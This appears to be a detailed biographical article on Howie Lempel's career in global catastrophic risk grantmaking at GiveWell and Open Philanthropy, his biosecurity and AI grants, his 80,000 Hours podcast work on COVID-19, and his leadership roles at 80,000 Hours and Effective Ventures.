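# Howie Lempel's career: GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and after

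## Who is Howie Lempel, and which organisations has he worked for?

Howie Lempel is a nonprofit manager and adviser whose career has centred on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks of worldwide harm, such as an extreme pandemic or a disaster from advanced AI. He was the first program officer for these risks at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A program officer sets a funder's strategy for a field, and finds and recommends grants in it. Lempel later became chief of staff and then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, he ran Effective Ventures UK, the charity to which 80,000 Hours belonged, for about a year. He rejoined Open Philanthropy at the start of 2024 and temporarily led its GCR work.

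His career is on record largely because the organisations he worked for tend to announce changes of leadership in public. Open Philanthropy recommended just under $800 million in grants in 2023, according to *Managing Director, Global Catastrophic Risks*, its advertisement for a permanent head of the work Lempel had led as interim. The global catastrophic risks portfolio alone came to several hundred million dollars a year. In *Introducing Open Philanthropy’s New Leadership Team*, Alexander Berger, the chief executive who hired Lempel for his second period there, described 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures UK, both of which Lempel had run, as "two of our major grantees". Lempel has therefore worked for both the funder and organisations it funded.

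### Education and early jobs

Lempel has a BA in mathematical economics and social studies from Wesleyan University, according to his Open Philanthropy staff biography. He worked as a research assistant on US economic policy at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and on white-collar crime at the Manhattan District Attorney's office. None of his published biographies dates these jobs or makes clear which came first.

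He then spent two years at Yale Law School, which he left to work on what became Open Philanthropy. It is less certain that Yale came after everything described above. During his law school summers he worked as a public defender in Louisiana, representing people who could not pay for a lawyer, and at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), on lawsuits against prisons over poor conditions. He also led an animal law reading group with fellow student Lewis Bollard. When Open Philanthropy later needed someone to run its grants on farm animals, Lempel referred Bollard, according to Good Ventures' *Incoming Program Officer*.

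The biographies agree on the outline of Lempel's career but differ in detail. 80,000 Hours, in its *Author archive*, and Effective Ventures, whose boards introduced him as interim chief executive on 30 January 2023, both wrote that he spent two years at Yale Law School. Open Philanthropy wrote only that he "studied at" the school. All three wrote that he left Yale for the grantmaking job, and none mentions a law degree, which normally takes three years in the United States. Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures call him the first program officer for global catastrophic risks, while 80,000 Hours calls him "a program officer". Only Open Philanthropy mentions Wesleyan or places him in the District Attorney's white-collar crime bureau. Effective Ventures left out the summers in Louisiana and at the ACLU.

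The sentence on Brookings and the District Attorney's office is nearly identical in the 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures biographies, so one is probably based on the other. The biographies therefore confirm one another less than their number suggests. However, none contradicts another, and the employers who published them could have checked them.

According to 80,000 Hours, Lempel joined the Open Philanthropy Project while GiveWell was incubating it. Open Philanthropy describes that period as "when we were still a project of GiveWell". By both accounts, his first grantmaking job was, in organisational terms, a job at GiveWell.

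### The four organisations

GiveWell looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, mainly in global health, and directs donors' money to them. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, former analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, founded it in 2007, according to a newspaper article in Innovations for Poverty Action's *GiveWell and Evidence-based Philanthropy*. It directed $1.5 million in 2010 and nearly $400 million in 2024, according to its job advertisement *Research Analyst*. It was still small when Lempel worked there. *GiveWell staff growth* (2016), a count from archived copies of the staff page, lists 11 people in December 2013 and 18 in November 2014.

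Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs. GiveWell usually picked charities that met fixed criteria, while GiveWell Labs took on the wider question of cause selection, or which problems a funder should work on, before choosing any grants. In *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013*, Karnofsky (2013) wrote about how to divide staff time between GiveWell's usual work and GiveWell Labs. GiveWell's partner in GiveWell Labs was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In August 2014 the partners announced a new name, the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell then added to older posts such as *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas*.

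Open Philanthropy split from GiveWell gradually. At a board meeting in June 2016, Hassenfeld counted 15 full-time staff for each side and 8 shared operations staff. Between mid-August and mid-September, GiveWell took a large group of people off its staff page, and Open Philanthropy's team page listed them instead. According to *GiveWell staff growth*, on 10 September 18 people worked only for GiveWell, 20 only for Open Philanthropy, and 2, including Karnofsky, for both. Berger (2024), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the organisation would turn seven, ten or thirteen that year, depending on how one counts, which puts its founding in 2017, 2014 or 2011.

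Today it advises donors on grants in two portfolios, one for global catastrophic risks and one for global health and wellbeing. It chooses causes by their importance, tractability (whether a funder can help make progress) and neglectedness (how little money or work a problem already receives relative to its size). By the end of 2024 it had nearly 150 staff.

80,000 Hours researches and advises on careers with a large social impact. Its name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life. It publishes its research online, runs a podcast and a job board, and advises people one to one, all for free. Benjamin Todd led it for ten years before Lempel took over, according to Todd's announcement (80,000 Hours, 2022). It has since narrowed its main focus to helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds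 of intellectual work. *80,000 Hours review* (80,000 Hours, 2025) lists that change among the main developments since 2022.

Effective Ventures (EV) is the joint name of two linked charities, EV UK and EV US. They acted as fiscal sponsors, meaning that they housed projects that were not separate legal entities and were legally responsible for them. The projects included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. All were part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. EV noted that many people in the movement thought the projects were independent nonprofits. There were two charities because tax relief on donations generally depends on the country where a charity is established. Until November 2022 neither charity had a chief executive, and the head of each project reported directly to the boards. EV later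 decided to move every project into its own legal entity, according to its *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board*.

### Who funded whom

Most of the money behind Lempel's grantmaking jobs came from Tuna and Moskovitz. In November 2013, as part of GiveWell Labs, Good Ventures gave GiveWell $675,000 for research costs so that it could hire consultants to look into subjects such as geoengineering, criminal justice reform and malaria. Good Ventures became Open Philanthropy's main funder as Open Philanthropy grew, and still was in 2024, when other donors supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*).

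Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours and EV UK. It also gave money to the charities GiveWell recommends, rather than to GiveWell itself, and Berger put that sum at $87 million for 2024.

The organisations also shared people. In January 2023, Claire Zabel sat on the board of EV UK, which oversaw Lempel as interim chief executive. She also led Open Philanthropy's GCR capacity building team, which funds groups that help people start working on global catastrophic risks. Lempel's counterpart at EV US, Zachary Robinson, had just been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. When Lempel moved from EV UK to Open Philanthropy, the two organisations already had close financial and staff ties.

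### Posts and dates

In the table below, "stated" means that Lempel or an employer gave the date, "inferred" means that the date follows from other dated evidence, and "unknown" means that no source gives the date.

The 2014 start date for Lempel's first grantmaking post comes from Berger, who wrote that Lempel led the first work on global catastrophic risks that year. He may have joined GiveWell earlier. No end date for the post has been published, but he was at 80,000 Hours by May 2022. Open Philanthropy says he held "various roles" at 80,000 Hours and names only the two listed in the table.

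Lempel left his role as chief executive of 80,000 Hours between late November 2023 and January 2024. On 29 November, 80,000 Hours still called him its outgoing chief executive, and he had left the role by January, when 80,000 Hours (2024) named Niel Bowerman as the next chief executive. His departure date from EV UK is known only from a forecast. In Effective Ventures' *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK*, which was online by 24 October 2023, Lempel wrote that he expected to leave around the middle of November.

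The end of Lempel's interim post at Open Philanthropy is the least certain of the recent dates. He had left the post by 6 March 2025, when Berger presented a leadership team in which only Berger and Emily Oehlsen remained from the year before. The advertisement for a permanent managing director set a deadline of Sunday 1 December, which fits 2024, but Lempel may still have held the post during the search.

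Forethought's undated profile, *Howie Lempel*, lists his latest roles. He sits on the board of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and consults for and advises people and organisations working on that transition.

| Organisation | Post | Start | End | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution | Research assistant, US economic policy | Unknown | Unknown | 80,000 Hours |
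| Manhattan District Attorney's office | White-collar crime work, title unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Open Philanthropy |
| Public defence in Louisiana | Public defender, law school summer work | Unknown | Unknown | Open Philanthropy |
| ACLU | Prison lawsuits, law school summer work | Unknown | Unknown | 80,000 Hours |
| Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell | Program officer, GCRs | 2014 or earlier (inferred) | Unknown | Berger; Open Philanthropy |
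| 80,000 Hours | Chief of staff | Unknown | May 2022 (inferred) | 80,000 Hours |
| 80,000 Hours | Chief executive, on leave from mid-November 2022 | May 2022 (stated) | Between 29 November 2023 and January 2024 (inferred) | 80,000 Hours; 80,000 Hours; 80,000 Hours |
| Effective Ventures UK | Interim chief executive | Mid-November 2022 (stated) | About mid-November 2023 (inferred) | Effective Ventures; Effective Ventures |
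| Open Philanthropy | Senior adviser, GCRs | Start of 2024 (stated) | Unknown | Berger |
| Open Philanthropy | Interim managing director, GCRs | Week of 1 February 2024 (stated) | By 6 March 2025 (inferred) | Berger; Berger |
| Forethought | Board member | Unknown | Unknown | Forethought |
| Various clients | Consultant and adviser on the transition to AGI | Unknown | Unknown | Forethought |

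## What did he do at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before 2017?

Lempel started at GiveWell as a researcher and took over its work on global catastrophic risks in the autumn of 2014. He led it until some time between May 2016 and April 2017. He helped decide which risks to fund and studied biosecurity, the effort to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether natural or caused by people. He also handled a few early grants and looked for a specialist to take over biosecurity. His fullest account of the job is a long interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Howie Lempel on why we aren’t worried enough about the next pandemic*, published on 23 August 2017.

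### Arrival and departure

No source gives the date when Lempel joined GiveWell. The nearest dated evidence is from 30 October 2014, when Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* that Lempel had been investigating the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large US nonprofit, and was moving into a role leading the GCR work. Good Ventures had agreed that July to give $3 million to Pew's criminal justice policy work, according to GiveWell's *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts* (2014). Lempel told Wiblin that he spent his "first year or so" mainly on research for choosing causes. By March 2015 Open Philanthropy was moving most of its effort from that research to grants and hiring, which suggests that he arrived around the start of 2014. This is a rough estimate, because he was speaking from memory.

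In the published biographies, Lempel left Yale to become a program officer for GCRs, but according to Karnofsky's update, he worked on Pew first. GiveWell had also begun studying these risks before he worked on them. *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski* (Berger and Rosenberg, 2013) records a discussion of bioterrorism and pandemics with an expert at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and Berger wrote the June 2014 overview of possible GCR causes. When Berger later credited Lempel with leading the "first work" on GCRs in 2014, he probably meant the deeper investigations that began that autumn.

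Open Philanthropy still called Lempel its program officer for GCRs in its account of a May 2016 grant. He had left the role by 1 April 2017, according to Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which describes him as "formerly" the program officer.

### Choosing causes

Lempel described cause selection as a process of narrowing down a long list. In May 2013 GiveWell had a list of about 100 causes it could investigate at a "shallow" level, according to GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013). Lempel was one of the people who did these quick reviews. He read up on a problem, then talked to perhaps two or three experts about who was already working on it, which promising solutions nobody was pursuing, and what a donor could add. In one such conversation, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Michael Osterholm, Director, Center for Infectious Disease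 Research and Policy*, GiveWell asked how the US government and private organisations prepared for pandemics and where money was short.

Staff then compared the causes on three tests: scale (how many people a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness and tractability.

For global catastrophic risks, staff used a more specific test of scale. They wanted to protect long-run progress, such as the fall in global poverty, so they looked for events that could disrupt the course of civilisation. As a rule of thumb, this meant events that could kill hundreds of millions of people in a short time. The candidates included pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, asteroids and new technologies.

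Causes that did well went on to deeper study. Two or three conversations are not much evidence for dropping a problem, and the deeper study could not correct mistakes about causes that had already been dropped. Still, Lempel thought that having money to spend made the research more disciplined. A funder has to ask how much money a field could absorb and whether others have a good reason for staying away, which sometimes only potential grantees know. Wiblin said he thought 80,000 Hours had copied its framework for comparing problems from Open Philanthropy.

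Open Philanthropy's goal for 2014 was to make substantial commitments to a few causes, probably giving each a staff member for several years and $5–30 million a year. A March 2015 update replaced this plan with a longer ranked list. Open Philanthropy now aimed to be close to at least one "big bet" within six months, meaning either a full-time hire or a grant of $5 million or more. Biosecurity was top of the list of global catastrophic risks, above geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), risks from AI, and geomagnetic storms (disturbances from the sun that might damage power grids).

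### Biosecurity under the three tests

Biosecurity passed the test of scale because of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which Lempel said killed 3–5% of the world's population. Wiblin said the same share today would be 200–300 million people. A natural pandemic that might happen once a century could therefore reach the threshold. The experts Lempel consulted disagreed about whether the same virus would do as much harm now, since medicine has improved but diseases also travel faster.

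Neglectedness was harder to judge because governments already spend heavily on public health. Lempel said that biosecurity was "pretty unique" among Open Philanthropy's causes in this respect. He saw two gaps. Biosecurity had almost no funding for policy advocacy and think tanks, which governments often cannot fund, whereas nuclear security had several established advocacy groups. Governments also paid little attention to the worst pandemics, as opposed to the more frequent outbreaks that most public health work deals with.

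Whether biosecurity is neglected depends on how broadly the field is defined. It is not neglected if all disease control counts, but Lempel thought that even governments neglected work aimed at the very worst pandemics. He said that it was "a little hard to define" what counts as spending on pandemics.

The case for tractability was that a small amount of private money might influence how governments spent much larger sums. Open Philanthropy was unsure how much the Ebola outbreak in West Africa would draw in other funders, but said it would be surprised if they soon paid for most of the promising work.

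### Hiring a specialist

Lempel's job changed once biosecurity was the top priority. He said that for most of his time there, the main task in biosecurity was learning the field, starting to set a strategy and finding someone to run the programme, rather than making grants. He went to conferences, worked out what each organisation did, looked for kinds of organisation that the field lacked, and asked people he had come to know for advice on whom to hire. He compared recruiting a program officer to choosing a grantee, since both are bets on someone else's judgement.

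Open Philanthropy wanted a specialist because the field was complicated. A strategy could involve governments, international bodies, nonprofits or companies, and choosing one meant weighing near-term natural outbreaks against later engineered ones. Open Philanthropy's job advertisement, *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, asked for a recognised expert, ideally with at least ten years' relevant experience and five in a leadership role. The program officer would start as a GiveWell employee and spend $10–15 million a year at first.

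Lempel told Wiblin that he had no scientific or medical training, had spent a year to a year and a half learning about the field, and was speaking as "a novice trying to get to know the field".

Open Philanthropy hired Jaime Yassif for the post. She had been a science and technology policy adviser at the US Department of Defense, where she worked on oversight of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, according to Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members*. The announcement is undated, but she was handling grants by August 2016, so the search ended at most about 17 months after Open Philanthropy made the hire its highest priority.

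The programme grew quickly after that. Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million in grants, according to U.S. Congress' *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021). The programme's total has since passed $260 million across more than 140 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. The two biosecurity grants that Lempel discussed with Wiblin came to $820,000, about 0.3% of that total. Lempel probably contributed more to the programme by making the case for entering the field and searching for someone to lead it.

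### The two biosecurity grants

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense was a group of former senior US officials who questioned experts at four meetings in Washington and then recommended changes to US policy. Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, a former secretary of homeland security, chaired it. Open Philanthropy learned of the panel in early November 2014, just after Karnofsky had announced Lempel's new role. By early February 2015 the panel had raised only about $125,000 of its roughly $570,000 budget. All its early money came from the biodefence industry, and uncertainty about funding had delayed its third meeting. Good Ventures gave it $300,000 that April.

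Lempel led the investigation of the field and attended three of the four meetings. Open Philanthropy made the grant because it hoped the panel would improve US policy. It also wanted to see how a varied group of experts would rank the field's problems, which its own staff did not feel able to do.

Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the panel. A similar report in 2011 seemed to have changed little. The panel focused on defending the United States, while Open Philanthropy cared about the whole world. Open Philanthropy also expected the panel to give relatively more weight to threats such as anthrax, which can kill many people but does not spread from person to person.

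Lempel told Wiblin that the early signs were "incredibly successful", although he had not followed all the later work. The panel had met Vice President Joe Biden, Congress had held several hearings, and some of its members seemed likely to take up the cause. He had not expected quick policy changes.

When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in August 2016, it reported that the panel had published 33 recommendations and that bills in both houses of Congress contained language matching two of its three main proposals, for a White House council to coordinate biodefence and for a national biodefence strategy. Neither bill had become law, and Open Philanthropy accepted that similar legislation might have appeared without the panel. Its assessment also relied partly on material from the panel's own staff. The results are reasonable evidence that policymakers were listening to the panel, but they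 do not show that the country had become better prepared.

The renewal was for $1.3 million. Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* (2017) records a further $500,000, and Open Philanthropy later added $2,588,162 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* records another $2.97 million in February 2020 to the panel, which had taken that name by then. Together with the first $300,000, these grants total about $7.7 million.

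The other grant went to iGEM, an international competition in which students modify organisms to do useful things. Lempel gave the example of a team that had designed bacteria to test the purity of drugs such as heroin. He said the students were not working with anything particularly dangerous, but some would become leading synthetic biologists and might handle more dangerous organisms later. The grant was meant to teach them safe habits early and to find out which methods of teaching safety would also work among amateur biologists outside the competition.

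Lempel had been in regular contact with iGEM's safety advisers for about a year before Open Philanthropy recommended the grant of $520,000 over three years. The grant included $450,000 for a new staff member, who would screen projects before teams began work with potentially dangerous materials, and $70,000 for a workshop. Open Philanthropy's main worry was that the competition might take up most of the new employee's time, leaving little for the wider field.

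In August 2017 Lempel said it was too early to know whether the grant had worked. Open Philanthropy renewed its support twice, giving $420,000 over two years and, according to its *iGEM*, another $940,000 in April 2020. The renewals suggest that the funder was satisfied, but they are not evidence that the students became more careful.

### An early AI grant

Lempel also worked on an early AI safety grant, which was larger than the two biosecurity grants combined. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Open Philanthropy had paused its own study of AI risk to wait for the event, and Lempel and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt attended on its behalf. After the conference, an open letter convinced Open Philanthropy that a wide range of experts took the risks seriously. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million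 for research, and FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of it.

Lempel reviewed the first round of applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy then concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August 2015. FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants.

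Lempel was Open Philanthropy's main contact throughout. Musk's money had to be spent evenly over three years, which made it hard to use the whole budget on shorter projects. Lempel helped redesign project budgets, and Open Philanthropy thought that about ten projects would otherwise have lost some of their value. He also told FLI what was confusing or worrying applicants, including the rules on overhead costs and the make-up of the review panel.

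In its April 2017 review, Coefficient Giving estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off for funding before it offered its grant. Six of those had gone fairly well. Lempel thought the benefits of taking part justified the money, but he was less confident that they justified the substantial time he had spent.

### A funder's power over grantees

Wiblin asked Lempel whether people flattered him because he had money to give away. Lempel said they did, and that this was one of the hardest parts of working for a foundation. People want to please a funder, so it takes a lot of work to build enough trust for them to be honest or critical.

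The FLI grant is a documented example of the problem. FLI was Open Philanthropy's partner in choosing projects but was also asking it for money, so it had reason both to point out weak proposals and to make them look strong. FLI shared all the proposals and estimated how many were of high quality. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong ones than that estimate had implied.

### His views on pandemics

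In the interview, Lempel said that a natural pandemic was the most likely source of a major outbreak in the next several years. He would not estimate the chance that he or Wiblin would die in one, and said that most experts would not give a figure either. Instead, he cited Bill Gates, who had written that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a pandemic. COVID-19 began just over two years after the interview. According to Coefficient Giving, it caused tens of millions of excess deaths over five years, more than Gates's figure but well below the hundreds of millions that Open Philanthropy used as its threshold.

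Over the longer run, Lempel was more worried about outbreaks caused by people, through weapons or laboratory accidents. Natural selection doesn't favor a pathogen that kills all its hosts, which may limit how deadly natural pathogens become, but someone who wanted to do harm could remove that limit. Making a biological weapon was still extremely hard in 2017, although he expected it might become easier.

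His main example of accident risk was a set of experiments on a flu strain that killed 40–50% of the people known to have caught it but did not pass between humans. Scientists had made the strain spread between ferrets, which serve as a model for human breathing. If such a virus escaped and infected half the world, as he said the 1918 flu had, it could kill about a quarter of humanity. He called this a worst case and said nobody knew whether the altered virus could spread between people.

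He thought the world was badly prepared to catch an outbreak early. Contact tracing, in which health workers find everyone a patient has met, works only while there are few cases. Most tests look for one disease at a time, so a doctor who sees a fever in a region with malaria may never test for a new disease. Governments have a reason to hide outbreaks, because reporting one can lead to boycotts and closed borders. The World Health Organization had few staff to send, and during the Ebola outbreak it had to wait for countries such as the United States to volunteer help.

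Lempel blamed some of these gaps on governments' short time horizons. Congress renews most agencies' funding every few years and asks what results they achieved. A vaccine for a rare but terrible disease will seem to have saved nobody until the year it is needed, so agencies have an incentive to work on common diseases or to prepare for a repeat of the last crisis. He said he found the response to the Zika virus disillusioning. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spent months asking for money, while Congress asked why the agency could not use funds set aside for Ebola. He acknowledged that lawmakers might act faster against a deadlier disease.

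He based his argument for private money on this. Advocates could press governments to plan for unlikely disasters, and researchers could work out policies before anyone needed them. He favoured tests that could identify an unknown pathogen and methods for designing vaccines quickly. He was less keen on keeping spare vaccine capacity idle, because he doubted it would keep political support. Sooner or later there would be a minor outbreak of a common disease, and people, including policymakers, would ask why the capacity wasn't being used.

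He was also sceptical of broad bans on powerful biological technology, since someone would probably develop it anyway and it could bring large medical benefits. He made an exception for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen, and thought scientists should have to show a substantial chance of benefit before doing them.

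## Which posts did he hold at 80,000 Hours?

Lempel joined 80,000 Hours in 2018 as a strategy researcher. He became chief of staff, probably in 2020, and chief executive in May 2022. After about six months as chief executive, he went on leave to run Effective Ventures UK, and he did not return to the role. In 2020 he also hosted or co-hosted several episodes of the organisation's podcast, which contain most of what he said in public during these years.

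### Strategy researcher

No source gives the month Lempel started. When Wiblin interviewed him in August 2017, he introduced Lempel as someone who had worked at Open Philanthropy until recently. Wiblin later told listeners that Lempel had joined 80,000 Hours in 2018. In its December 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours named two new staff, Lempel and the careers adviser Michelle Hutchinson, and wrote that both hires had gone better than expected. The team grew that year from 9.3 to 12.6 full-time equivalents.

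80,000 Hours measured its results in "plan changes", cases in which someone moved to a higher-impact career at least partly because of its advice. It rated each one 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 by how much extra good it expected the change to do. In 2018 it decided to concentrate on changes rated 100, which involved larger shifts into more senior positions. It recorded ten of these that year, as many as in all previous years combined, but its total score fell below 2017's and missed the target.

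80,000 Hours did not spell out what a strategy researcher did, but Lempel's job seems to have combined research with some guidance of junior colleagues. In 2018 he and Wiblin wrote an article on how people trying to do good accidentally make things worse. The organisation also planned to hire a research analyst in 2019, partly to write about careers in policy, with Wiblin as the analyst's manager and Lempel as mentor.

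In February 2020, 80,000 Hours called Lempel and Wiblin "researchers", and on 17 April it called Lempel its "Strategy Advisor". Both titles may describe the same job.

### Chief of staff

Lempel was chief of staff by November 2020, according to the annual review that 80,000 Hours (2020) first shared with its largest donors that month. The organisation edited the review before publishing it in May 2021, but wrote that the substance was mostly unchanged. He therefore probably took the post between mid-April and November 2020.

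Under a new structure, Lempel and three others reported to Todd. Arden Koehler ran the website, Niel Bowerman ran one-on-one advice, and Brenton Mayer ran internal systems. Lempel later led the organisation, followed by Mayer on an interim basis and then Bowerman.

Lempel's only stated duty was to manage Wiblin, the head of the podcast. Todd had reorganised the team so that it could grow. Todd had wanted to add 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff in 2020 but added only about one, which he counted among the year's bigger mistakes. He now proposed adding 4.5 in 2021 and 7.5 in 2022.

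Lempel's job grew beyond the podcast. By May 2022 he was "already doing several parts of the role" of chief executive, according to Todd, who did not list them.

### The first COVID-19 episodes

Lempel hosted or co-hosted at least six episodes released between February and August 2020. He made two of them, both about COVID-19, with Wiblin and no outside guest. In *What we do and don’t know about the 2019-nCoV coronavirus*, released in February, they spent 75 minutes on how contagious the new virus was, what share of patients it killed and how likely it was to spread out of control.

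80,000 Hours had almost never covered current events. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wiblin acknowledged that doing so could distract the organisation or give it "a reputation for amateurish commentary". He thought he and Lempel knew enough to comment sensibly, and that such episodes could help people discover 80,000 Hours.

They recorded the second episode on 19 March and released it within hours. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) warned in *Rob & Howie on the menace of COVID-19* that they were accepting a higher risk of errors to publish quickly. Lempel told listeners, as he had told Wiblin in 2017, that he was not an expert.

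Wiblin said he had become more confident in their judgement because events had largely matched what they expected in January and February. Lempel thought that sounded about right but said he had not gone back to listen. He also said he had not foreseen that a country as large as China could contain a respiratory disease that had already spread so far.

Lempel spent much of his part in the discussion on the infection fatality rate, the share of all infected people, tested or not, who die. The world then had about 225,000 confirmed cases and 9,300 deaths, a raw rate of around 4%. Lempel expected most estimates of the true rate to fall between 0.8% and 1.6%. He relied on an Imperial College London modelling group's assumption of 0.9% for Great Britain and on an estimate of 1.6% based mostly on Chinese data. He explained that countries short of tests tend to test the sickest patients, which makes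 the disease look deadlier than it is.

He expected the rate to rise wherever patients outnumbered ventilators and the staff to run them. He declined to estimate the increase because it was unclear how much access the Chinese patients had had to this equipment.

### The interview with Greg Lewis

80,000 Hours called the next COVID-19 episode Lempel's "hosting debut". He had already co-hosted an interview with Phil Trammell, released on 17 March, about patient philanthropy, the idea that donors may do more good by waiting to give. A month later he interviewed Greg Lewis without a co-host in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. Lewis had worked as a doctor and was acting head of biosecurity research at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

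The first part covers the disease and what governments could do about it. Lempel then asked how COVID-19 compared with the catastrophic biological risks that Lewis studied. Lewis defined these as events large enough to endanger humanity's long-term course, and thought COVID-19 was not one. He mentioned a rule of thumb that the danger begins when an event kills 10% of the world's population. That would have been nearly 800 million people, at the upper end of Open Philanthropy's old threshold.

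In this part of the interview, Lempel often argued the sceptic's side. He asked why any state would use biological weapons, since they did not seem very effective and might harm its own people. He suggested that states had even less reason to acquire weapons that could cause a global catastrophe. Lewis replied that some governments might see biological weapons as a poor country's substitute for nuclear weapons, that governments do not always act rationally, and that a secret programme may do things its leaders never authorised.

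Lempel also said he had always been a little confused about why there had been so little bioterrorism. When he used to raise this with people in global health security, some told him to compare the few attacks with the number of deaths from common diseases. Lewis conceded that his worry went against the track record. Several terrorist groups had tried to obtain biological weapons and found it much harder than they expected, but he was not sure it would stay that hard.

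Lempel then said he still found it "really challenging", as he had when he was a grantmaker, to judge whether these risks were neglected given heavy government spending. Lewis struggled with this too. As an example of neglect, he cited the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, which he said had three or four staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant. Lewis advised most people to work inside existing institutions, where a small shift in how others spent their money could achieve more than a new project. Lempel had made a similar case for private funding in 2017.

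Near the end, Lempel asked what Lewis thought of the effective altruism movement's response to the pandemic. Lewis said it was good overall and that many people in the movement had recognised the danger early. He then complained at length about overconfident amateurs. He cited an 80,000 Hours article on accidental harm, apparently the one Lempel had written with Wiblin, and said people had not always followed its lessons.

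Lempel disagreed with some of this. One of Lewis's complaints was that people were rediscovering textbook ideas such as right censoring, which here means that an early count of deaths is incomplete because some recent patients may still die. Lempel replied that someone who worked this out alone would still get the right answer. He asked whether Lewis objected to the wasted effort or to the failure to credit the right people. Lewis said that the problem in this case was inefficiency, but that some amateurs had also recommended bad ideas.

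They also differed over cloth masks. Lewis was very unsure whether widespread use would help or harm, and thought people should check the research carefully before recommending it. Lempel agreed that some of the riskier ideas did not seem wise, but he was not convinced that promoting cloth masks had been a mistake given what people knew at the time. He accepted that people should not buy medical masks once it was clear that doctors desperately needed them.

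Lempel then raised the two episodes that he and Wiblin had made as non-experts, and asked Lewis whether 80,000 Hours was making mistakes. Lewis suggested inviting specialists such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch instead. Lempel worried about wasting the specialists' time, whereas he and Wiblin were, he said, "unusually low cost". He said it was not obvious that they should have made the episodes, but that the right question was whether the episodes had done harm.

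Lewis did not think they had done much. His larger worry was that the pandemic would draw new people into biosecurity, a field that needs caution, and that 80,000 Hours had not set them a good example. Lempel's test doesn't really address this worry, because it is hard to tell whether an episode has made its listeners less careful. When Lewis said that people without the relevant background should be more afraid of being wrong, Lempel said he did not know which way he leaned. He told listeners that he had found the criticism useful and reminded them that Lewis's overall verdict on the movement was positive.

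### Other interviews in 2020

The next interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), came out on 9 July. Garfinkel was another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He said in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode* that he and Lempel had recorded the interview about a year earlier, so Lempel was already interviewing guests in mid-2019, well before his official debut.

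They discussed the main arguments for working on AI rather than other problems, from the perspective of people who prioritize the long-term future. They started with the risks that AI might destabilize politics or permanently lock in a bad state of affairs. They then turned to the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, known as the alignment problem, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of it. Later in the interview, they discussed the "brain in a box" scenario, in which advanced AI arrives suddenly as a single system, and what would follow if progress were smooth instead.

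*Shruti Rajagopalan on what India did to stop COVID-19* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) came out on 13 August. Lempel had wanted to interview Rajagopalan, an economist at George Mason University, after seeing her work on pandemic policy in India. Wiblin said that 80,000 Hours had until then deliberately avoided commenting on how developing countries were responding, because neither its staff nor its guests thought they knew enough. Inviting someone who had studied the subject was close to what Lewis had recommended in April, although Lempel may have thought of it independently.

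Lempel asked what an economist could add to the study of a pandemic, why India had taken so long to see many cases and whether its death rate was surprisingly low. Rajagopalan answered that the official death rate was an underestimate because India registered only about 70% of deaths. She said the usual way to correct for this, comparing total deaths with the previous year's, did not work because total deaths had fallen during the lockdown. They also discussed what makes a good constitution and talked about Emergent Ventures, a fund for risky and unusual projects. Rajagopalan directed the fund's Indian grants.

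### Chief executive

Todd announced in May 2022 that he was handing over to Lempel. He wrote that he had "become less excited about overseeing several aspects" of the organisation's day-to-day operation. 80,000 Hours asked its board to consider the handover, and the board recommended Lempel as "the best person to take the org to its next level of scale".

Lempel was to become chief executive that week and complete the handover in about a month. Todd expected it to go smoothly, partly because of the work Lempel was already doing as chief of staff. Todd became president, with no set responsibilities. He planned to write, help with outreach, advise on strategy and the website, and explore other projects in effective altruism.

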